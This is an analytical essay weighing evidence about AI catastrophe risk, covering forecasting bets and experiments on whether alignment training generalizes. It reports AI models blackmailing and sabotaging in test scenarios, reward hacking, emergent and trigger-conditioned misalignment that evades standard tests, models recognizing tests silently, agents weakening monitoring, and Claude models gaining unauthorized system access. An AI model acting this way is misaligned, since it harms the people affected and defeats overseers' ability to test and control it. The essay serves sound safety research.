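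Kokotajlo likewise says that when the data don't settle the question, people can examine the arguments and assumptions behind each theory and ask which is simpler. The history of astronomy supports him, but such reasoning was trustworthy there because Newton's physics had succeeded on many questions that people could check. The pessimists' theory relies on ideas such as the analogy with evolution, which have no comparable record of predicting how trained AI systems behave.

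Kokotajlo finds it frustrating that people who once denied that human-level AI was coming now accept it but dismiss the rest of MIRI's view as unfalsifiable. MIRI deserves credit for taking the possibility seriously early. But evidence that AI will pass the danger threshold is weak evidence of what will happen when it does. Kokotajlo's critic also noted that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the same broad predictions about powerful AI without expecting doom.

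In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, one participant looked for predictions in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found the claims that an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician working with Claude has since proved that hypothesis. But, as the participant had pointed out, such predictions have no deadline, so the failure of any particular AI would not have refuted them.

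### Why the relation is not always symmetric

The same participant argued that two theories are not equally falsifiable when one permits more outcomes than the other. If one theory implies that the sky is green and another implies that it could be any color, a blue sky refutes only the first.

Under Bayes' rule, a theory can already lose support for permitting too much. Suppose one theory gave friendly chatbots a 90 percent chance and a vaguer one gave them 50 percent. The arrival of friendly chatbots favors the first theory by a factor of 1.8, though hostile chatbots would have favored the vaguer theory by a factor of five. The vaguer theory therefore loses a little support whenever the bolder one is right. Its supporters can avoid this loss by claiming afterward that they too would have given friendly chatbots 90 percent, unless they recorded their probabilities in advance.

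A prediction without a date is also hard to refute. The participant's example was the belief that Jesus will return. Kokotajlo replied that every day without a return is slight evidence against it. That is true if the believer thinks the return could happen on any given day. But pessimists think an AI below the danger threshold is very unlikely to take over, so the absence of a takeover before AI reaches that threshold is very little evidence against their view.

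When two theories have given the same probabilities to everything observed so far, people can prefer one only because of their priors. Barnett starts from a low prior because technological progress has not led to doom before. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a number. After n cases without a disaster, it puts the chance of one in the next case at 1/(n + 2). If a hundred major technologies have caused no extinction, the next one has about a 1 percent chance of causing it under this rule.

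This figure depends heavily on what AI is compared with. AI might belong with other technologies, or it might be more like the arrival of a more intelligent species, as humans were for the many species they have driven to extinction. The record of past technologies is also biased, because if one had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, although a record of smaller disasters would not have this problem.

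Optimists also make an untested claim about very powerful AI. S.K. argues that anyone who rejects the pessimists' case must think that such AI is impossible, that developers can make it safe by testing weaker systems, or that alignment carries over easily. Barnett and colleagues rely on repeated testing and repair, which have worked for cars and planes but which nobody has tried on a system that could defeat its testers.

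### How the objection bears on 99 percent and 10 percent

The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of doom above 99 percent. The demand for predictions is a serious problem for an estimate that high, but a much smaller one for an estimate of 10 percent.

Suppose a theory implies that catastrophe is 99.9 percent likely, and that the risk is 5 percent if the theory is wrong. If t is the probability that the theory is right, then

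risk estimate = 0.999t + 0.05(1 − t).

An estimate of 99 percent requires being about 99 percent sure of the theory, and that confidence would be very hard to justify when the theory is disputed and has passed few distinctive tests. A person can reach 10 percent by giving the theory only about a 5 percent chance of being right. Someone could accept nearly everything Barnett says about missing predictions and still give it that chance.

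The objection also applies to very low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12 percent can give the theory at most about a 0.12 percent chance of being right, even if there is no risk when the theory is wrong. Another participant in Kokotajlo's exchange argued that most people who want to slow AI down claim only that the risk is at least 5 percent, or that nobody knows. The participant also argued that nobody understands AI well enough to rule out a 5 percent risk. An optimist could cite the record of past technologies, but would first have to show that AI belongs in the same category.

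Even a moderate estimate of catastrophe risk may justify drastic action. S.K. argues that if superintelligent AI had an 80 percent chance of creating a utopia and a 20 percent chance of committing genocide, nobody should build it until the chance of genocide was negligible. Barnett is much less willing to stop AI development because he expects AI to be very good for people alive today. They could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about a pause because they weigh the benefits of AI differently.

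### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

If a theory makes few predictions of its own, one can look at how well its supporters have predicted other things. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful, and in November 2021 they found that their forecasts differed on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

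In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his forecast as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as at least 16 percent. He later treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16 percent because Yudkowsky had not revised it. With those forecasts, a win for Yudkowsky would favor him by a factor of two, which Christiano called one bit of credit. A loss would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit.

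In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. It had been somewhat unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

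Christiano had written in advance that a win would raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent. Each change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two, which is substantial evidence about the speed of AI progress. But he thought the result would provide little evidence about deeper questions, such as whether progress is usually continuous in fields that attract a lot of investment.

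The result is even weaker evidence about catastrophe. Suppose someone thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be right about AI progress, and put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent if Yudkowsky was right and 20 percent if Christiano was. The win should raise that person's estimate only from 25 percent to about 27 percent.

The market did better than both men. One reader reported betting it down from 58 to 40 percent soon after it opened. Even at 40 percent, it beat Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.5 under the same scoring rule, more than his margin over Christiano. Another reader, who also took Yudkowsky's side, believed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than Yudkowsky's 16 percent. His win therefore supports a view of AI progress that many people held without sharing his expectation of doom.

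The medal also depended partly on luck, because a slightly different set of problems could have changed it with the same models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

The bet was never likely to provide much evidence. Even if Yudkowsky's 16 percent was exactly right, it would yield only about 0.05 bits in his favor on average, because he was much more likely to lose than to win. Moving an observer from even odds to 99 percent confidence takes about 6.6 bits, which would require seven wins like this one in a row, or about 130 independent bets of this kind with average results.

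Christiano wanted more bets and looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky answered that he had named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end was close. Their predictions differed, but the answer might come too late to use.

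### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a related question in 2008, mostly in blog posts, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI would at some point improve itself far beyond everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many AIs and their owners to improve together, as part of a growing economy.

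*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches about 700 pages of their debate for predictions that later events could test. It judges the two men by how much the next 15 years would have surprised their followers.

| Yudkowsky's position | Who looked better in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Entering facts about the world by hand, as the Cyc project does, will not lead to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
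| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project will seldom help others | Hanson |
| Algorithms will matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| A good design can do without most accumulated human knowledge | Unclear |
| A few big insights will be enough | Unclear |

The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though one could argue for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky's worst mistake was estimating that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Modern AI has depended on vastly more computing power. Yudkowsky could still say that better researchers would have needed less, and that claim is hard to disprove.

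Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed several of these judgments. One would have judged the question of sharing in Yudkowsky's favor, since developers mostly train new systems without reusing what older ones learned. Another thought Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that deep learning should not have worked at all. A third said that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true once the outcome is known.

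Some of the judgments are also out of date. In 2023, one reader sided with Hanson on human knowledge because the leading systems imitated human experts and mostly produced no new knowledge. Later systems have proved theorems that no human had managed to prove, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view, although they still learned from human writing first. The main question, whether one AI will suddenly pull far ahead, remains open.

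Scoring a single document at least limits the temptation to pick examples that suit one side. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* covers more of Yudkowsky's career, but it deliberately emphasizes the negative parts of his record because newcomers seemed unaware of them. Examples chosen this way can correct an exaggerated reputation, but they can't be used to calculate an accuracy rate.

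Even a fair score would be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, because the predictions in the table are about how people will build AI and how its abilities will spread, not whether AI will turn on people. It is also unclear which risk estimate a person would adopt by deferring to Hanson. The essay initially put his estimate of doom below 1 percent. One reader replied that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30 percent, and another pointed out that many people would call even his optimistic futures doom.

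## Experiments on whether alignment training carries over to new situations

To study whether training can give an AI the aims its developers intend, researchers can train a model in one way and measure what it does in situations the training did not cover. This is a more direct test than looking at a person's record of forecasting test scores and medals, which is little evidence about the question. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2025, and each camp has some results to explain.

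### Three conditions for useful evidence

An observation made today favors one camp over the other only if the camps gave it different probabilities beforehand. A pleasant conversation with a chatbot favors neither camp because both expected it.

People must also be able to interpret the result without already knowing which camp is right. When OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring they were under, people could see evasion or over-persistence, depending on what they already believed about the agents' motives. A measured rate of blackmail in a test is easier to agree on, because both camps can accept that the rate fell even if they disagree about why.

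Finally, the mechanism behind the result should still operate past the danger threshold. For example, researchers learn a lot about present models by reading their written reasoning. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so evidence that depends on written reasoning may not apply to more powerful models.

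Generalization, or how behavior learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training, clearly meets the first condition. Barnett and colleagues see "a much closer and more predictable relationship" between training data and behavior than the analogy with evolution suggests, and conclude that "You do get what you train for." Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, writing that there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers think they are asking for and what they get. They apply this to what the AI is actually learning to do, the preferences it develops, and how it acts on those preferences once it has more power. Nobody can observe the last below the threshold, but experiments can provide evidence about the first two.

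Neither camp stated probabilities for particular experiments in advance, so anyone who puts a likelihood ratio on a result is partly guessing.

### Teaching a model to give advice

The results most encouraging to optimists come from Anthropic, which tried to find out why its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests and how to prevent it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted as an agent with software tools. The researchers think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI behavior from human writing, including science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

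The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
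| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least. In these data, the model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own; it only helped a user think through a hard choice. Yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also did better on a separate, automated audit of many other kinds of misconduct, where training on cases like the test had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training.

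The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted an answer to each user, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

These results favor the optimists on whether good behavior can carry over to a very different setting. If optimists would have given a 60 percent chance that some training this unlike the test would nearly eliminate the misbehavior, and pessimists 30 percent, the result favors the optimists by a factor of two. But training on ten thousand examples of a model refusing to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent, which is evidence against the view that developers get what they train for. If optimists would have given a 20 percent chance of so small an effect,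 and pessimists 40 percent, the two results would cancel out.

A pessimist can also point out that the researchers call several of their own findings surprising and do not fully understand why the methods work. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that training shapes an AI's aims in predictable ways, and a method that works for unknown reasons is consistent with their view. An optimist can reply that developers rarely need to predict what will work if they can try things and measure the results. Anthropic found a problem, tried several remedies and kept the best, which is the process that Barnett and colleagues expect to make AI safe.

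### When the training does not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues had similar success training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and earns rewards.

A related experiment at OpenAI mostly failed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, trained another on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly, and gave the third no such documents. All three then received the same training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code, with no safety training.

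On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the models ranked as expected, although the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs usually scored about the same as the one trained on documents about bad AIs. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three models were statistically indistinguishable. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that training on descriptions of misconduct may have made it easier for the model to learn to avoid it.

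This is evidence for the pessimists, since opposite training data often produced much the same behavior. The evidence is fairly weak, perhaps a factor of 1.5, because an optimist can say that the later training outweighed the documents. Anthropic's reinforcement learning, unlike OpenAI's, rewarded harmless behavior, so it may have reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI also used only one collection of stories, and says that more data, or data introduced earlier, might have worked.

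In an update published seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey is more pessimistic about Anthropic's own models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives no success rate, but Anthropic's interpretability team studies the causes of unwanted model behavior and has probably seen many unpublished attempts.

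Lindsey's statement is consistent with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Some of their training carried over well, but their first attempt, which used examples like the test, did not. A report on the methods that worked best will look better than an account of how attempts usually go. Lindsey's statement should make people less confident that the next method will succeed, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measured success of the advice data.

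Poor average results matter less if developers can tell good methods from bad ones. If one method in ten carries over to new situations, a reliable test lets developers keep it and discard the other nine. But if the test also passes a third of the bad methods, three of the four that pass will be bad.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that such a search can work. AI agents looked for ways to train away ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. They proposed methods, tried each in about half an hour of training, and kept improving their scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced human researchers, who had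 up to eight hours each.

That favors the optimists, perhaps by a factor of two, because a search that optimizes for benchmarks could easily have found tricks that worked only on those benchmarks. Pessimists can answer that all ten faults already had good tests, while the fault they fear most is one that an AI would hide from any test people know how to write.

### Narrow bad training that spreads

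Other experiments train a well-behaved model to do something harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer programming requests with insecure code and not tell users it was insecure. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and other groups have since reproduced it in several models.

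The model praised Nazis although nobody had trained it to, which counts against the idea that training produces only what its data contain. Developers train on far more text than they can check, and if a few thousand bad examples can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, developers may not be able to predict how their data will affect it. A likelihood ratio of two or three in favor of the pessimists' view seems reasonable.

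Optimists can answer that the damage was at least intelligible. Bad training made the model worse in general, as though it had learned to play a villain, rather than giving it some unrelated and incomprehensible aim. If a model's good and bad habits are linked in this way, the effects of good training should spread too, as those of the advice data did, and developers would not have to teach each value separately. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found the effect partly predictable. It varied a lot between test questions, but a model's internal activity when reading the questions before the narrow training helped predict which ones it would later answer badly.

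In the most worrying follow-up, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined the remedies. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25 percent. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22 percent when only 20 percent of the examples were insecure code.

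The cue can be much less obvious than a request for code. The same researchers trained models on recipes, some of which contained a poisonous ingredient, but only if the dish was fish. A GPT-4o model trained on 20 percent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved well when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time. Training a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior had a similar effect. The model no longer misbehaved on standard tests, but it still did when prompts resembled code.

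A tester who does not know the cue will probably miss the misconduct. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the cue, and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those. A test of 1,000 random conversations would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of finding any misconduct, but a model that holds a million conversations a day would misbehave in about 25 of them.

Pessimists can take this as a small, controlled example of an AI that passes its tests and misbehaves afterward. However, this model misbehaves when a prompt resembles its harmful training data, whether or not misbehaving would achieve anything, while the AI they fear would wait for an opportunity. Optimists can therefore say that the model's behavior follows its training data closely, since it does harm in the fish-related contexts where it learned to. The experiment is better evidence that standard tests miss bad behavior than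 that training produces hidden aims.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

In the experiments on insecure code and poisonous recipes, people deliberately wrote the bad examples, but reward hacking can start unintentionally when a flawed test rewards a model for cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat in this way can become misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the researchers also found that a model could remain misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

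*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers trained models repeatedly and compared the runs where a model learned to cheat with the runs where it did not. Misalignment clearly increased at about the time cheating began, and the runs without cheating showed no such increase. This suggests that the cheating caused the misalignment, rather than the training in general.

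The researchers then tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, which they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but in other situations it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The effects of learning to cheat therefore depended heavily on how the instructions described it. One plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat learns only how to do the task, without also learning to be the sort of AI that breaks rules.

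If that is right, convincing the model in advance that cheating is compatible with being well aligned might provide the same benefit. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by training a model on artificial documents meant to instill that belief. The model then professed the belief far more often, even when the researchers argued against it, and judged its own cheating more favorably, but it still became misaligned. A model's apparently sincere beliefs about its conduct may have little influence on how its training generalizes.

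Together these results probably favor the pessimists by a factor of about three. A common flaw in ordinary training can make a model worse in ways nobody rewarded, and one sensible remedy failed for reasons that are not obvious. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages it.

An optimist can reply that the solution is to fix the rewards, since models that never cheated showed no ill effects. The optimist can add that, in the meantime, inoculating a model with a short instruction removes most of the harm. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation, similar instructions could trigger misconduct, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when a model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train their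 best models.

Real incidents suggest that companies cannot yet reliably make alignment training carry over to new situations. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests in which testers had turned off some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* since Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous year. Those methods nearly eliminated blackmail in fictional dilemmas, but evidently did not make later models scrupulous when finishing a difficult technical task.

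### What deliberately flawed models can show

Biologists can breed fruit flies and mice with a particular defect and compare them with healthy ones, which makes these animals useful to study as "model organisms". AI researchers borrow the term for a model they have deliberately given a fault, such as the one that learned to write insecure code. They can use such a model to answer questions that they could not answer by watching ordinary chatbots for years.

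If investigators find no bad motive in an ordinary chatbot, it may have none or they may have missed it. Researchers who deliberately train a bad motive into a model know it is there, so they can measure how often a method finds it. They can also train an otherwise identical model without the motive and compare the two to isolate the effect of that training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. AI investigators with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than investigators without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the fault. Anthropic also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's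 internal activity represented the situation as a test but its answers did not mention this.

A clean result is informative when we know how often the method works. Suppose an audit finds the fault in 80 percent of deliberately flawed models and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound ones. If it finds nothing wrong with a new model, the odds that the model has such a fault fall by a factor of almost five. A pessimist would lower their estimate of that chance from 90 percent to about 65 percent, and an optimist would lower theirs from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

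The pessimist can object that faults researchers plant deliberately are probably easier to find than ones that develop unnoticed. If the audit would catch only 20 percent of natural faults, the pessimist's 90 percent would fall only to 88. This objection is serious, but researchers can test it. They can have one team hide a fault as well as it can and another team look for it, or let faults develop through flawed rewards, as in the experiments on cheating. If detection rates stay high as the faults become more natural, the objection becomes weaker.

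Model organisms are better at showing what can happen than how often it will. The insecure-code experiment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread to other situations, but it does not show what fraction of ordinary training runs contain anything bad enough to cause this. Estimating risk from these findings would also require knowing that fraction.

### Whether results below the threshold apply above it

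Pessimists can respond to every encouraging result that it only shows good behavior carrying over between situations in which an AI could not take over. In their view, what matters is whether good behavior would carry over to a situation in which the AI could.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* supports this with the analogy of a network trained to recognize forks. Testing the network on a new fork of similar design, seen from familiar angles, goes only slightly beyond its training. Testing it on a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, goes much further. The essay says that most tests of AI resemble the first case, while the second resembles training a chatbot and hoping it will be fit to run the world. Even the advice experiment, which went further beyond the training than most, stayed within fictional office dramas.

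But if results below the threshold provide no evidence about behavior above it, this applies to failures as well as successes. Emergent misalignment, reward hacking, and the six incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares list would then not be evidence for pessimism.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. A bridge that collapses under a car will not hold a truck, but a bridge that holds a car may still collapse under a truck. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree that a new training method has a 40 percent chance of passing a demanding test, and that if it fails, it has only a 1 percent chance of working past the danger threshold. If it passes, the optimist gives it a 70 percent chance of working there and the pessimist 10 percent. Before the test, their estimates are about 29 and 5 percent. A failure brings both down to 1 percent, so they agree. A pass raises them to 70 and 10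 percent, which widens the gap from about 24 percentage points to 60.

Even so, the pessimist's estimate has doubled. A pessimist would learn nothing from a success only if they thought that methods that pass are no more likely to work than methods that fail. That is hard to defend if developers train the dangerous AI in much the same way as present ones. Its aims would still come from the adjustments that training makes to a network, and it would matter just as much whether those adjustments instill a general principle or a narrow habit. The ability to win would change how an AI acts on bad aims, but it would not explain how the AI got them.

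The pessimists' answer is much stronger if a model already has hidden aims and knows that it is in training. The advice data may then have taught it only what its developers want to see, so the experiment fails the condition that people can interpret the result without already knowing who is right. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking what situation the model believes it is in, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, or by using models too weak to keep up the pretense.

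Few people on either side of the debate think present methods will work indefinitely. *Returning to ARC* notes that even those who are optimistic about monitoring AI and removing its incentives to seize power usually expect these methods to fail eventually, when people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will be, and the methods may well fail at the same time. The timing matters a great deal because if alignment training still works on AI somewhat more capable than the best human researchers, that AI could help find methods for its successors. People will have to find those methods without that help if the training stops working earlier.

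This helps explain how someone can accept nearly all the good news and remain worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Teaching Claude Why*, wrote that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned". He thought the choice between trusting the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical human would be close, and said he would probably choose Claude, but he was still very worried about future models.

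## Evidence on how goals and errors change as models grow more capable

Someone who trusts present models but fears future ones expects something to change as AI becomes more capable. If the change is gradual, it might show up as a trend across models even though no single model would reveal it. Suppose two theories agree that today's models misbehave in 8 percent of a set of tests, but one predicts that the rate will halve with each generation and the other predicts that it will double. After three generations, the predicted rates are 1 percent and 64 percent.

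The camps have reason to expect different trends in how random AI errors are, how strongly a useful AI must pursue its own aims, and how often AI misbehaves.

### Whether errors become random or systematic

Pessimists fear an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Its errors would be a form of bias, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high. An AI whose errors were mostly variance, like those of a scale that reads high or low at random, could still cause terrible accidents, but it would be less likely to carry out a takeover.

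Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are all inconsistent.

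"The Hot Mess of AI" tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time.

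Hägele and colleagues found mixed results by model size. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random than smaller models' on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at identifying the lowest point than at moving toward it consistently. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a goal nobody trained it to have.

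The claim about size has not held up well. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the incoherence measure tends to rise with accuracy. A model that answers each question correctly eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, because its typical answer is right and all its error counts as variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125.

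Suppose a weak model and a strong one each answer 100 questions ten times. The weak model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions and slips twice in ten tries on 20 others. The strong model always gives the same wrong answer to five and slips twice in ten tries on ten others. Variance makes up about 9 percent of the weak model's error and 29 percent of the strong model's. By this measure the strong model seems three times as incoherent, even though it slips half as often.

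Graham and colleagues applied four other measures of consistency to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest questions, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures. After this reanalysis, the results by size give little support to the idea that AI becomes less consistent as it improves.

The result for longer reasoning holds up better. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question and found that the longer ones varied more, even though they were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering. That may be the right explanation, but long tasks in the real world also offer many ways to go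 wrong, so the finding could still apply to them.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI on mortgage applications, seems to point the other way. It poses each question twice with different documents. Depending on the model, an error on the second version was 3 to 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a correct answer, and the paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. But ratios this high could also arise because some questions are harder than others. A model that always answered five-sixths of the questions correctly and flipped a coin on the rest would have a ratio of 11 without holding any false beliefs.

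RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the result would be little comfort even if it were true. A very capable AI might make almost no errors, and if those few were random, it would score as extremely incoherent but could still work effectively against people. One of the study's authors replied in the comments that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would vary between copies of the AI and over time. The same author had revised the study's blog summary to clarify that the measure does not cover how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

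That is a serious limitation here. The author also said that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, but it would do so only once it acted. Until then it would give the intended answer in every test and add to neither bias nor variance. The study also assumes that developers have specified the training objective well. Hägele and colleagues worry that if they have not, the resulting errors, such as reward hacking, would be systematic and would come to dominate as models improve.

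Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and deliberately flawed versions of it 175 questions, 20 times each. GPT-4.1 described itself consistently, but a version trained on insecure code claimed five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, often said it was Hitler, but it was just as likely to bring up Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" Narrow training can therefore make a model act maliciously without giving it stable malicious aims, so such models are poor substitutes for the patient schemer that pessimists describe.

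Pessimists would have trouble explaining agents that could finish month-long projects but whose unauthorized actions stayed random, so that running the task again usually avoided them. If those actions instead became more alike, for example if copies working on unrelated tasks kept acquiring access they did not need, that would be hard for optimists to explain. Not every pessimist would accept the first test. One commenter on RobertM's post thought an incoherent AI could still displace humanity, much as people displace ants without being especially coherent. Anyone who extends either trend past the danger threshold must also assume that mistakes on questions with known answers resemble unintended aims, and that no model is hiding its aims.

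### How much drive useful work requires

In 2023 a reader of Ruthenis's essay asked how strongly a system has to pursue its own goals to reach a given level of ability. People usually have to offer animals food or another reward to get work out of them, and language models might have turned out the same way. For example, GPT-4 could have written code because it loved its user and wanted to escape to make the user happier, which the reader would have found terrifying. Instead, developers had built a model that did impressive intellectual work and was easy to steer.

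The reader thought this observation favored, by a factor of only 1.5 or 2, the possibility that AI could greatly speed up science without having dangerous goals. Similar observations should count for more, the reader thought, as AI comes closer to human abilities. Ruthenis answered with a story about a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby technological civilization and concludes from the puppy's loyalty that the civilization means no harm. The reader replied that this comparison would be fair only if language models were no more capable than puppies.

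Ruthenis had argued that models like GPT-4 lacked the dangerous kind of cognition, so their lack of drives could not count against that theory. But the theory does rule out a system that can automate all research without being able to choose its actions for their consequences. Other pessimists expect systems that can do long tasks to have this ability. Another commenter on RobertM's post argued that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that AI companies hope to build would be useful only if it were good at pursuing long, complex goals.

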